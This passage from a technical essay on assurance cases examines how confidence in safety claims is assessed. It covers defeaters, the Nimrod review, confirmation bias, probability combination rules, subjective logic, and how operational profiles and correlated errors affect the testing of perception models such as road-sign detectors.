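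Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, mark each claim as true, false or uncertain, without using numbers. They ask whether the evidence points clearly one way, whether its meaning is uncontroversial, and whether its source and methods are trustworthy. Their example is a trained model that finds cracks in photographs about as well as human experts who look at the same photographs. But experts normally inspect the real surface at close range, and might find more cracks that way. Until someone checks this, the claim that the model matches a normal inspection stays uncertain, however well the model does on photographs.

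Under Hafver and colleagues' rules, the top claim is uncertain as long as any claim it depends on is uncertain. This points the team to the missing comparison, but a case with one open question gets the same result as a case with fifty. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real cases.

Engineers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence in a claim, as Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) explain in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* Some think that refuting a defeater only restores the confidence they had before anyone raised the doubt. Others think that a claim deserves more confidence once it has survived a challenge. Some authors score an argument by counting resolved defeaters, writing 9|10 when the team has resolved 9 of 10. A team could improve this score by adding and resolving easy defeaters, and the score does not show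 whether the unresolved defeater is trivial or fatal.

It is also hard to know when to stop looking for objections. Bloomfield and Rushby would stop once people have challenged the argument so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. But a team that has no more objections cannot easily tell whether it has reached that point or has failed to think of some.

### Nimrod and the criticism of safety cases

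Authors are badly placed to find their own mistakes, because they usually believe the system is safe before they start writing. The Royal Air Force lost the Nimrod aircraft XV230 over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, about 18 months after the Nimrod safety case was completed. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, which found that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The safety case, which the inquiry called "a lamentable job from start to finish", was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

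The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A sensible assessor would count that record as evidence. But people who regard the conclusion as settled have little reason to search for new hazards, and the safety case was supposed to make them search.

The Nimrod review appears to accept that safety cases can find hazards. Its summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, describes the Nimrod safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* gives a more critical account, in which the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. It uses Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system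 is safe and spend little time making it safe.

The review also kept a written case among its remedies. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, it proposed "Risk Cases" that would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. DE&S, the defence ministry's equipment organisation, records that the review also led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates defence aviation independently. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, later told the nuclear industry in a speech that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on attitude (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He recalled that his review had discouraged the constant use of PowerPoint because it led audiences to watch instead of think.

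Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, describe this as one of the main criticisms of safety cases and trace it to Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*.

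The bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. He assumed that they don't, which a good accident record alone cannot establish. Another engineer, who had found a safety case useful on a three-year rail project, agreed that the bias exists but thought it affected every kind of regulation.

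That reply leaves open whether safety cases make the bias worse. A contributor to the discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) took Leveson to mean that regulators who use safety cases are more likely to pass an unsafe system than regulators who check for specific required measures. He accepted that this might be true but objected to calling it confirmation bias. Testing the claim would require accident records from similar industries under both kinds of regulation.

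Supporters of safety cases have accepted some criticisms of them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) rejected some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write the case at the end, but they considered confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, went further, reporting research showing that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

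Asking people to look for defeaters gives them a reason to work against the bias. One practitioner told Diemert and colleagues about a company that had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the company first tried to doubt its own arguments systematically, it found about 25 problems that ordinary work on the earlier cases had apparently missed, and about a dozen were hard to fix. This is a single recollection.

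### Evidence that would look the same either way

Confirmation bias can also affect how people weigh a single test result. If assessors are 98% confident in a claim before a test and 98.5% confident after it, their final figure is high, but the test contributed very little. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask them to compare their confidence before and after. Keynes's measure does this for a claim C and evidence E:

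log [ P(C given E) / P(C) ]

An expert who moves from 50% to 90% confidence gets a score of 0.26, using logarithms to base 10. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm" and would then ask a second question, which comes from Good's measure:

log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ]

This score requires the expert to estimate how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. A detector that works all year might pass the shuttle's June test 95% of the time, and one that fails every winter might pass it 90% of the time. The score is then only 0.02, so passing is almost no evidence that the detector works in winter. The most useful new evidence would be a result that is unlikely if the claim is false, such as a good result in December.

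Sometimes the evidence is accurate but answers a different question. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. It had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back from combat:

| Part of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of plane | 1.80 |

These figures, which seem to favour armour for the fuselage over the engine, left out the planes that did not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engine had few holes because planes with badly damaged engines had crashed, and advised armouring the parts with the fewest holes. A set of road images could mislead in the same way if the camera saved a picture only when an earlier detector had found a sign, because signs that were hard to detect would be missing from the test.

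Assurance 2.0 guards against this by requiring two claims for each piece of evidence. The first states what the team measured, such as the number of holes in returning planes. The second states what the argument depends on, such as where damage is most likely to bring a plane down. The team then has to justify the step from the first claim to the second.

### Six answers from the same three numbers

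Once assessors have given each of the lowest claims a probability, they need a rule for combining these probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend either multiplying the confidences of the subclaims or adding up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Both rules had the odd consequence that deleting a subclaim can raise the overall confidence. For example, if three subclaims have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.612, but deleting the third subclaim and all its evidence raises the result to 0.765.

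In August 2025 they stopped recommending these rules for general use. In their report of December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby choose the rule according to how the subclaims support their parent. The same three numbers can then give very different results:

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true; nothing known about how they depend on each other | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
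| All must be true; independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Steps in a sequence | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Separate parts with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Overlapping support; the weaker two add nothing | largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Independent and diverse support | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, so the choice of rule can matter far more than a small error in any of the three numbers.

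A claim has diverse support when different methods give reasons to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that it should never carry out. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods miss things independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence is 99.5%. Two subclaims with 49% confidence each give 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

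Even when the evidence is independent, this rule can overstate confidence. Suppose assessors are 80% confident in a claim before they see any evidence, and either testing or code analysis alone would raise this to 90%. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, Bayes' theorem gives about 95% for both together. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 99%, because each 90% already includes the initial 80%, and the rule counts it twice. Confirmation measures such as Keynes's would identify evidence that adds nothing, but they don't correct the double counting.

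The rule's treatment of the sideclaim errs in the other direction. If assessors are only 90% confident that testing and code analysis are diverse enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 0.9 and get 89.5%. They take this to mean that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing gave on its own, and extra support is no reason to trust the tests less. Even if the methods are not independent, the tests still justify 95%, so confidence should be about 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99%.

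In a partitioned argument, each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem. In one example, assessors place 60% of their concern on one hazard, 30% on a second and 10% on everything else, including both hazards at once. Their confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. The sideclaim is that the parts do not overlap and nothing is missing. Multiplying the average by the assessors' 99% confidence in the sideclaim gives an overall confidence of 89.6%.

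If the weights are the chances of each kind of dangerous event, this average makes sense as the chance that the system will cope with the next one. Many safety cases instead claim that every hazard is under control. The chance of that cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest part, so the weighted average is too high for these cases.

### Taking a dangerous AI function offline

Barrett and colleagues' study of safety cases for the most capable AI models contains an example of a sequence. The top claim is that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within one week, and it has three subclaims:

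- Monitoring detects any new kind of cyber attack within one day (48% confidence).
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of the detection (81%).
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false (56%).

When Barrett and colleagues did their work, Assurance 2.0 offered only the two older rules. Adding the doubts gives 52% + 19% + 44%, which is more than 100%, so confidence is zero. Multiplying gives

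0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22

Bloomfield and Rushby later explained why multiplication is right here even though the steps are not independent. Each figure is the confidence that a step will succeed if the earlier ones have. The 81%, for example, applies only after someone has detected the attack.

Other rules would have given very different results, with a plain average giving 62% and treating the steps as diverse support giving 96%. Both are wrong, because quick removal cannot make up for an attack that nobody noticed. Improving detection would help most. Raising confidence in it from 48% to 90% would lift the overall result to 41%, while perfecting the update step would lift it only to 27%. To reach 90% overall, the three steps would need about 96.5% each.

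Bloomfield and Rushby call the 22% exact, but strictly it is the chance that all three steps finish on schedule. The function might also be out of service within a week if a fast step made up for a slow one, for example if detection took two days, the update three and removal one. Confidence in the top claim should therefore be somewhat above 22%, but we cannot work out how far above from the three figures, because it depends on how often this happens.

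### One weak claim among twenty

Many other researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve of these methods in 2016 and 2017. They changed some of the numbers in the inventors' published examples and found that every method could produce implausible results. They concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

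In one of their examples, a claim has a subclaim for each of twenty hazards, 19 with 95% confidence and one with 10%. A plain average hides the weak subclaim because it is still about 91%. Somebody who looked only at that result might accept the system even though one hazard was almost certainly not under control.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They respond that nobody should calculate confidence until reviewers have checked the logic of the case and resolved its defeaters. Reviewers would not accept a subclaim with 10% confidence as true, so they would send the case back before anyone took an average.

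This answers the extreme example, but only because of the earlier review, which can miss less obvious weaknesses. Reviewers might well accept a subclaim with 80% confidence as true. If an argument has 19 other subclaims, each with 99% confidence, the average is 98%, but the chance that all twenty are true is at most 80%, and only 66% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the individual figures draw attention to weakly supported subclaims. That helps only if people read those figures as well as the final one. They also suggest using the older rules as an extra warning, which is a better safeguard. In this example, the doubts add up to 39%, leaving 61% confidence, and the gap between that and the 98% average should prompt someone to check the subclaims.

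Authors can also manipulate a plain average by changing how they divide an argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence have an average of 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9% with no new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this example contrived, because a partitioned argument should follow natural divisions and each smaller piece would normally have less evidence behind it. The weighted version of their rule avoids the problem more simply. If the original subclaim had half the weight, its ten pieces share that half, and the result stays at 72.5%.

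Bloomfield and Rushby's reply works best for an example about hazard lists. Under one earlier method, when confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it, so confidence in safety falls from 89.9% to 0.009%. A reviewer would have rejected the case with the doubtful hazard list anyway, but here the calculated confidence would also have revealed the problem.

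### Belief networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic

When subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with arrows showing what depends on what and tables of conditional probabilities. Software can then calculate how a change in one place affects the rest.

Their example is a program that testers check against an oracle, a source of correct answers. Developers derive both from the same specification, so one mistake in it can make both wrong, and the program may then pass its tests. In their network, an incorrect program passes 33% of the time, or 13% if developers first check that the specification is suitable for testing.

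The results of 33% and 13% do not follow from the inputs that Bloomfield and Rushby print. Their table gives a faulty oracle a 30% chance of passing an incorrect program, which leads to results of about 14% and 8%. To get 33% and 13%, the chance has to be about 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that they made the numbers up and that the comparison is what matters, and the comparison still holds because the extra check helps in both versions. But a reader would not notice the discrepancy without rebuilding the network, and a real case might contain dozens of such tables.

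Dempster-Shafer theory lets assessors leave some of their belief uncommitted. A car's camera might assign 0.5 to a traffic light being red, 0.1 to green, 0.2 to "red or yellow", and 0.2 to any of the three colours. Belief in red is then 0.5, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that the light is some other colour, is 0.9. The difference of 0.4 is the belief left uncommitted between red and other colours.

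Combining sources that disagree is harder. In a well-known counterexample by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert assigns 99% to cause A and 1% to cause C, and another assigns 99% to cause B and 1% to cause C. Dempster's original rule discards every combination in which the experts conflict, so C becomes certain even though both experts thought it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply Dempster-Shafer theory. They do not recommend it for assurance arguments.

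Subjective logic also separates disbelief from ignorance. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate that says how likely the claim would be without evidence. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

An assessor might review eight hazard lists by the same team and find that seven were complete. The assessor's opinion about the next list is then 0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. If 70 of 80 lists were complete, uncertainty would fall to about 0.02. Engineers can apply the same formulas to test results and operational data.

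*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole argument. Assessors give an opinion on each piece of evidence and each assumption. For every link, they also state how strongly the conclusion would follow if the premise were true, and what they would believe about the conclusion if the premise were false. The method then combines these opinions, using different operators for subclaims that must all be true, alternative safeguards, and separate evidence for the same claim.

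In their small example, the links have a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when the premise is true. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, and the other 0.14 is uncertainty. This usefully shows doubt about the reasoning that perfect test results would otherwise hide. But confidence falls more in long arguments than in short ones, as it did under Bloomfield and Rushby's old product rule. Simple multiplication across ten successive links of 0.95 gives about 0.60. An author could raise the result by leaving out intermediate steps, which would make the argument harder to check.

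Some of the operators also assume that pieces of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or model. Assessors can use averaging for dependent evidence, but they have to notice the dependence first. For a trained component, nearly all the test evidence may come from one dataset.

All these methods take time. Diemert and Weber estimated how much for a typical case of about 357 nodes, assuming that software fills in sensible defaults for four out of five reasoning steps:

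| Method | Decisions by the assessor | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 |
| Belief network | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 |

Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves, uses named levels of belief from "reject" to "certain". It loses its advantage if assessors have to write every rule in full. It then needs more than 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the belief network and 1,716 for Dempster-Shafer.

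The hours are rough estimates because Diemert and Weber chose the timings by intuition. They allowed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and half a minute for each decision about a reasoning step. If each evidence judgement took half an hour, the totals would be about 68, 69 and 136 hours. With either timing, reviewers spend most of the time deciding how far to trust the evidence, which a careful reviewer would have to do even without a formula.

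### What practitioners do

Few people who work on assurance cases use these calculations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, who averaged 16 years' experience in assurance and worked in industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Only two had applied a numerical method to a real system. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

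Everyone used review, but not everyone was satisfied with it. One participant thought people relied too much on peer review. Five distinguished ordinary review from checking step by step whether each conclusion in the argument follows from its premises. A review that only corrects spelling and diagram symbols adds little reason to believe the case. The checklists were mostly used to confirm that a case covered the topics in a standard such as UL 4600. They can reveal that a topic is missing, but they cannot establish that the argument about it is sound.

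Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only one was clearly positive. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers and regulators might trust it. One imagined telling a regulator that a system was safe with 86% confidence and then having to prove the 86%. Others doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable inputs, or pointed out that two assessors might choose completely different inputs.

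Eleven of the 13 critics knew about numerical methods but had never used one on a real system, so most of this distrust did not come from trying the methods. Of the two people who had, one gave no clear opinion. The other was positive and found it useful to show experts a provisional probability and let them correct it, because experts found this easier than producing a figure from nothing. Still, the critics' main objection, which Graydon and Holloway also raised, is that nobody has shown that the results are trustworthy, and the experience of two users is not enough to answer it.

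Participants also mentioned practical obstacles. Thirteen said that assessing confidence meant more work, which could be hard to justify to a manager with a deadline, and 12 said that the available guidance was inadequate. Ten had trouble interpreting the results. An assessor who calculates a confidence of 0.82 must still know the decision-maker's threshold to tell whether that is enough to release the system. Fourteen participants had used the results of confidence assessment, mostly from reviews and checklists, to communicate with managers and other stakeholders. Only six had used them to help decide whether to deploy the system.

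## Why one threshold fails when performance varies with inputs

A decision-maker who has fixed a threshold still has to know which conditions it applies to. Suppose a road-sign detector must find the sign in 95% of the frames that contain one. It finds 97.9% in clear air and 40% in fog, and fog makes up 5% of the frames on its route. Its overall score is

0.95 × 97.9% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 95%

so it passes. A second detector that finds 95% of signs in any weather gets the same score, but anyone who travels mainly on foggy mornings should much prefer it.

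### How the average moves

The weights in that sum come from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If the profile changes, so does the score, even though the detector stays the same:

| Share of frames in fog | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.9% |
| 1% | 97.3% |
| 5% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 92.1% |
| 20% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 69.0% |

A developer could therefore pass or fail depending on the month of the test. Comparisons between detectors can also mislead. A rival that finds 98.5% of signs in clear air and 45% in fog is better in both conditions, but if fog makes up 20% of its test frames, it scores 87.8% overall and looks worse.

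Some test sets are deliberately unlike the road, such as the difficult verification images that Paterson and colleagues describe. If half of the verification images were foggy, the first detector would score 69%, which is far from its rate in clear air, in fog or on its normal route. Testers can work out the rate for the route only if they record the results for each condition separately and weight them by how often each condition occurs on the route.

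In medicine, performance may vary between groups of patients. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men. Suppose the test cases have the same mix, and the model finds 90% of cases in men but only 60% in women (both rates are invented). It then finds 88% of all the test cases, but only 75% of cases in a hospital where half are in women. With a threshold of 85%, the model would pass on its test results but fail in that hospital. Even in a hospital that treats mostly men, it would miss four in ten cases in women.

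Equipment can have the same effect. If a tool finds 96% of tumours in images from a new scanner and 80% in images from an old one, it will find 84% overall at a clinic that images three-quarters of its tumours on the old scanner. Replacing the old scanner with a new one would raise that figure to 96% without any change to the tool.

Confidence in the measured detection rate also varies with the condition, and it is lowest in fog, where the detector is most likely to fail. A test of 1,000 frames with the road's mix of weather contains only 50 foggy ones. If the detector finds the sign in 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its rate in fog runs from roughly 27% to 55%. The same test estimates the rate in clear air to within about one percentage point.

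### Ten chances to see the same sign

A car usually has several frames in which to recognise a sign. Suppose it has ten, and the detector misses the sign in 5% of frames. If errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 5%. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, but the second risk is about 500 billion times the first.

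Fog makes errors coincide. Suppose it lasts for the whole approach to a sign, and errors are otherwise independent. For the first detector, the chance of ten misses is

0.95 × 0.021¹⁰ + 0.05 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,300. Almost all of this comes from the foggy approaches. An engineer who knew only the 95% average and assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three billion.

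Other causes can make errors correlated even within one kind of weather. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that is waiting to turn across traffic and misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. They consider errors caused by rain independent from frame to frame, but an error caused by the vehicle's reflective surface persists while the vehicle is in view. Their safety case template therefore allows a different formula in each condition for relating single-frame errors to a dangerous run of errors.

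Real detectors fall between the two extremes. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reported that detectors often found an object in one frame and lost it in the next, even when little had moved. Software that tracks a patch of the image from frame to frame can often fill such gaps, but it cannot help with a sign that the detector never found.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations in which a self-driving car followed another vehicle. Raising the detection rate for that vehicle reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. In that situation, a limit on the longest gap would have been a better requirement than a higher average detection rate.

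Such a limit is harder to test, because the unit of evidence is now the sign rather than the frame. A thousand frames may show only 100 signs, ten times each. If errors in frames of the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, the usual formula for clustered samples gives

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182

so the thousand frames say about as much about the miss rate as 182 independent ones.

### How many tests each condition needs

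The simplest statistical test requires an unbroken run of successes. If a detector succeeds with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95, this falls below 5% at 59 tests. After 59 straight successes, testers can therefore claim a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. For small failure rates, the number of tests needed at the same confidence is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 straight successes.

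Even a good detector can fail this test. One that succeeds 99% of the time has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 trials. Testers can allow for failures by planning a longer test in advance, with 93 trials if they allow one failure and 124 if they allow two.

The number of conditions is a bigger problem. The ranges of weather, light and damage in the stop-sign example make up to 1,728 combinations, so 59 tests of each would take 101,952 images. Even then, if the detector's success rate were exactly 95% in every combination, about 84 combinations would pass by chance. To keep the chance that any combination passed to at most 5%, testers would need 204 images of each, or 352,512 in total.

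The tests would also produce false alarms. If a detector succeeded 99.9% of the time in every combination and each combination were tested 59 times, about 99 combinations would still show at least one failure. A team that treated each of these as a weakness would look for problems that did not exist.

Testers can save effort by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. For example, they might test heavy fog with each level of damage and with each angle of glare, but not with every mixture of damage and glare. Covering each pair with 59 images could take as few as about a thousand images in total. This approach assumes that no serious weakness appears only when three conditions occur together, such as fog, low light and a half-hidden sign. Paterson and colleagues give that combination as one that experts might expect to be especially challenging.

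It is also easy to understate the uncertainty when errors are rare. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to the error rate measured in each condition. If m is the measured rate and N the number of tests, the margin is

z × √(m(1 − m)/N)

where z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. This works well if the detector makes a fair number of errors. But with no errors in 59 tests, m is zero, so the margin is zero too, and the formula treats the detector as perfect. The failure-free calculation supports only a claim that the error rate is below 5%. For conditions with few or no errors, testers should use an exact method.

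### Weighting thousands of small regions

Fog and clear air are conditions that people can name, but performance may also vary in ways that nobody has named. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed dividing the space of possible inputs into many small cells. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to images and robots. They estimate the probability λ that a model misclassifies the next input:

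λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The fog calculation used the same two probabilities for each of two large cells.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. To find the size, the team measures the smallest distance between two data points with different labels.
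2. Estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell, by smoothing the collected data into a continuous density.
3. Sample points within each cell and count how many the model misclassifies.
4. Weight each cell's error rate by how often inputs fall there, add up the results, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on artificial data in which each input was a point in a square, and the model had to assign it to one of two classes. The main example had 62,500 cells. They repeated the exercise with one sparse and one dense dataset:

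| Dataset | Error on test data | Average over cells, equally weighted | Average weighted by the operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the operational profile raised the estimate by almost two-thirds. The model made most of its errors near the boundary between the two classes, and the boundary ran through a part of the square where inputs were common.

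All three estimates are lower than the error on test data, and for the sparse dataset the difference is almost tenfold. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely changed the answer. But if the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate is already a direct estimate of λ, so a large gap is a warning that the method's estimates may be too low. A likely cause is how the method handles cells that contain no data. Nobody knows the correct label for these cells, so the method uses whichever label the model gives most often. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is largest for the sparse dataset.

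The upper bounds also need checking. For the main example, Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.49%, which is almost identical to the estimate. With that variance, their formula gives a bound of about 0.88%. The printed bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. Someone deciding whether the error rate is below 0.5% would reach opposite conclusions under the two readings.

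Images have too many cells to examine them all, so the team compressed each image into a few numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells. They applied this method to a simulated underwater robot that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Training the model on deliberately altered images lowered its estimated error rate. On a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warned that a loss of this size could make the model less reliable overall, even if it became more robust to small changes.

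The method rests on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues list openly:

- Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the team can estimate that distance from its data.
- The collected data represent the operational profile.
- All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label.
- The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
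- Errors in the estimates for different cells are independent.
- For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells.

The second assumption often fails, as they acknowledge, because developers usually collect balanced training data. The balanced dataset in the stop-sign example, for instance, does not reflect how often a driver meets each sign. A team can collect separate data for the operational profile, which takes relatively little effort because the data needs no labels.

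The sixth assumption affects the upper bound. Independent errors in thousands of cells largely cancel out. But if the smoothing in the second step puts too little weight on a whole region, the errors there are all in the same direction and do not cancel.

Even with these weaknesses, the method is useful because whoever writes the assurance case has to state how often each kind of input occurs, and a reviewer can then challenge the weights.

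### What 470 signs out of 480 support

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, ask how much assessors should lower a test score to account for the quality of the evidence behind it. They trained a network to classify German traffic signs and focused on signs for construction sites, where a car's automated system would have to hand control back to the driver. Only 480 of the 12,629 test images showed a construction sign. The network recognised 470 of these, a recall of 98%.

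They expressed this result in subjective logic as a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. They converted these values into a probability distribution for the true recall, with an interval from 95.6% to 99.1%, and suggested using the lower end. They called it a 95% interval, but its limits match those of a 99% interval. A 95% interval would start at about 96.2%, which could change whether a model passes a threshold of 96%.

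Herd and Burton next considered calibration, which is how closely the probabilities the network assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. If it assigns a probability of 90% to its answer for each of 100 signs, about 90 of the answers should be correct. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the assigned probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The score for construction signs was 0.004, which they considered fairly good. They then used the score to discount the first opinion, multiplying the belief and disbelief by their trust in the calibration and counting the rest as uncertainty. The lower limit fell from 95.6% to 94%.

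Although trust in the calibration was 99.5%, discounting for the remaining distrust roughly doubled the uncertainty about recall, as much as discarding more than half of the team's 480 images would have. The original uncertainty was only 0.004, so even half a percentage point of distrust (0.005) was large in comparison.

It is also debatable whether poor calibration should reduce confidence in recall. Herd and Burton argue that it can cause misclassifications and so bias the count. But the test already counts the construction signs that the network missed, whatever the reason it missed them. Calibration matters more if another part of the car uses the network's certainty scores, for instance to decide when to slow down. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further studies must check how well their results capture the real statistical uncertainty.

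Finally, they calculated how the lower limit for recall would change with coverage, the share of the specified combinations of conditions that appear in the dataset. They assumed values for coverage rather than measuring it. With 99% coverage, the limit fell to 91%, and with 90% coverage it fell to 70%.

In this example, we don't know how often the untested combinations occur. If they made up 10% of real use and the network failed every time, recall would still be about 88%, assuming it remained 98% elsewhere, so the lower limit of 70% would be too pessimistic. But if the untested 10% of combinations made up half of real use, recall could be as low as 49%, and the limit would be too optimistic. Coverage counts a freak storm and an ordinary wet evening as one combination each, so assessors need the operational profile to interpret it.

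### The same threshold in every condition

The most direct response to a misleading average is to require 95% detection in the worst condition. The first detector would then fail, because it finds only 40% of signs in fog. This requirement protects people who often encounter the worst condition, and nobody has to know exactly how common that condition is.

Such a rule can increase the total number of errors. Suppose the team retrains the detector so that it finds 90% of signs in both clear air and fog. Its worst result has risen from 40% to 90%, but it now misses the sign in 100 of every 1,000 frames instead of 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the errors are grouped. If they are independent within each kind of weather, the chance of missing a sign in every one of ten frames falls from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 10 billion. If the misses come from signs that the detector never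 recognises, the retrained version will miss twice as many signs.

The worst result also depends on how finely the team divides the conditions. "Fog" includes light mist, in which the detector may do well, and dense fog, in which it may find nothing. If the team keeps dividing, it reaches single images, where the worst result is zero for any detector that makes even one mistake. A worst-case threshold therefore needs a fixed list of conditions, and a developer who writes that list can hide a weak condition inside a broad one.

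Chance tends to push the lowest measured success rate below the true rate. If a detector's true success rate were 99% in all 1,728 combinations, and the team tested each 59 times, about five combinations would show four or more misses, giving measured rates of 93% or less. A team that compared the lowest score with 95% would reject a detector that was well above the limit everywhere.

### A separate threshold for each condition

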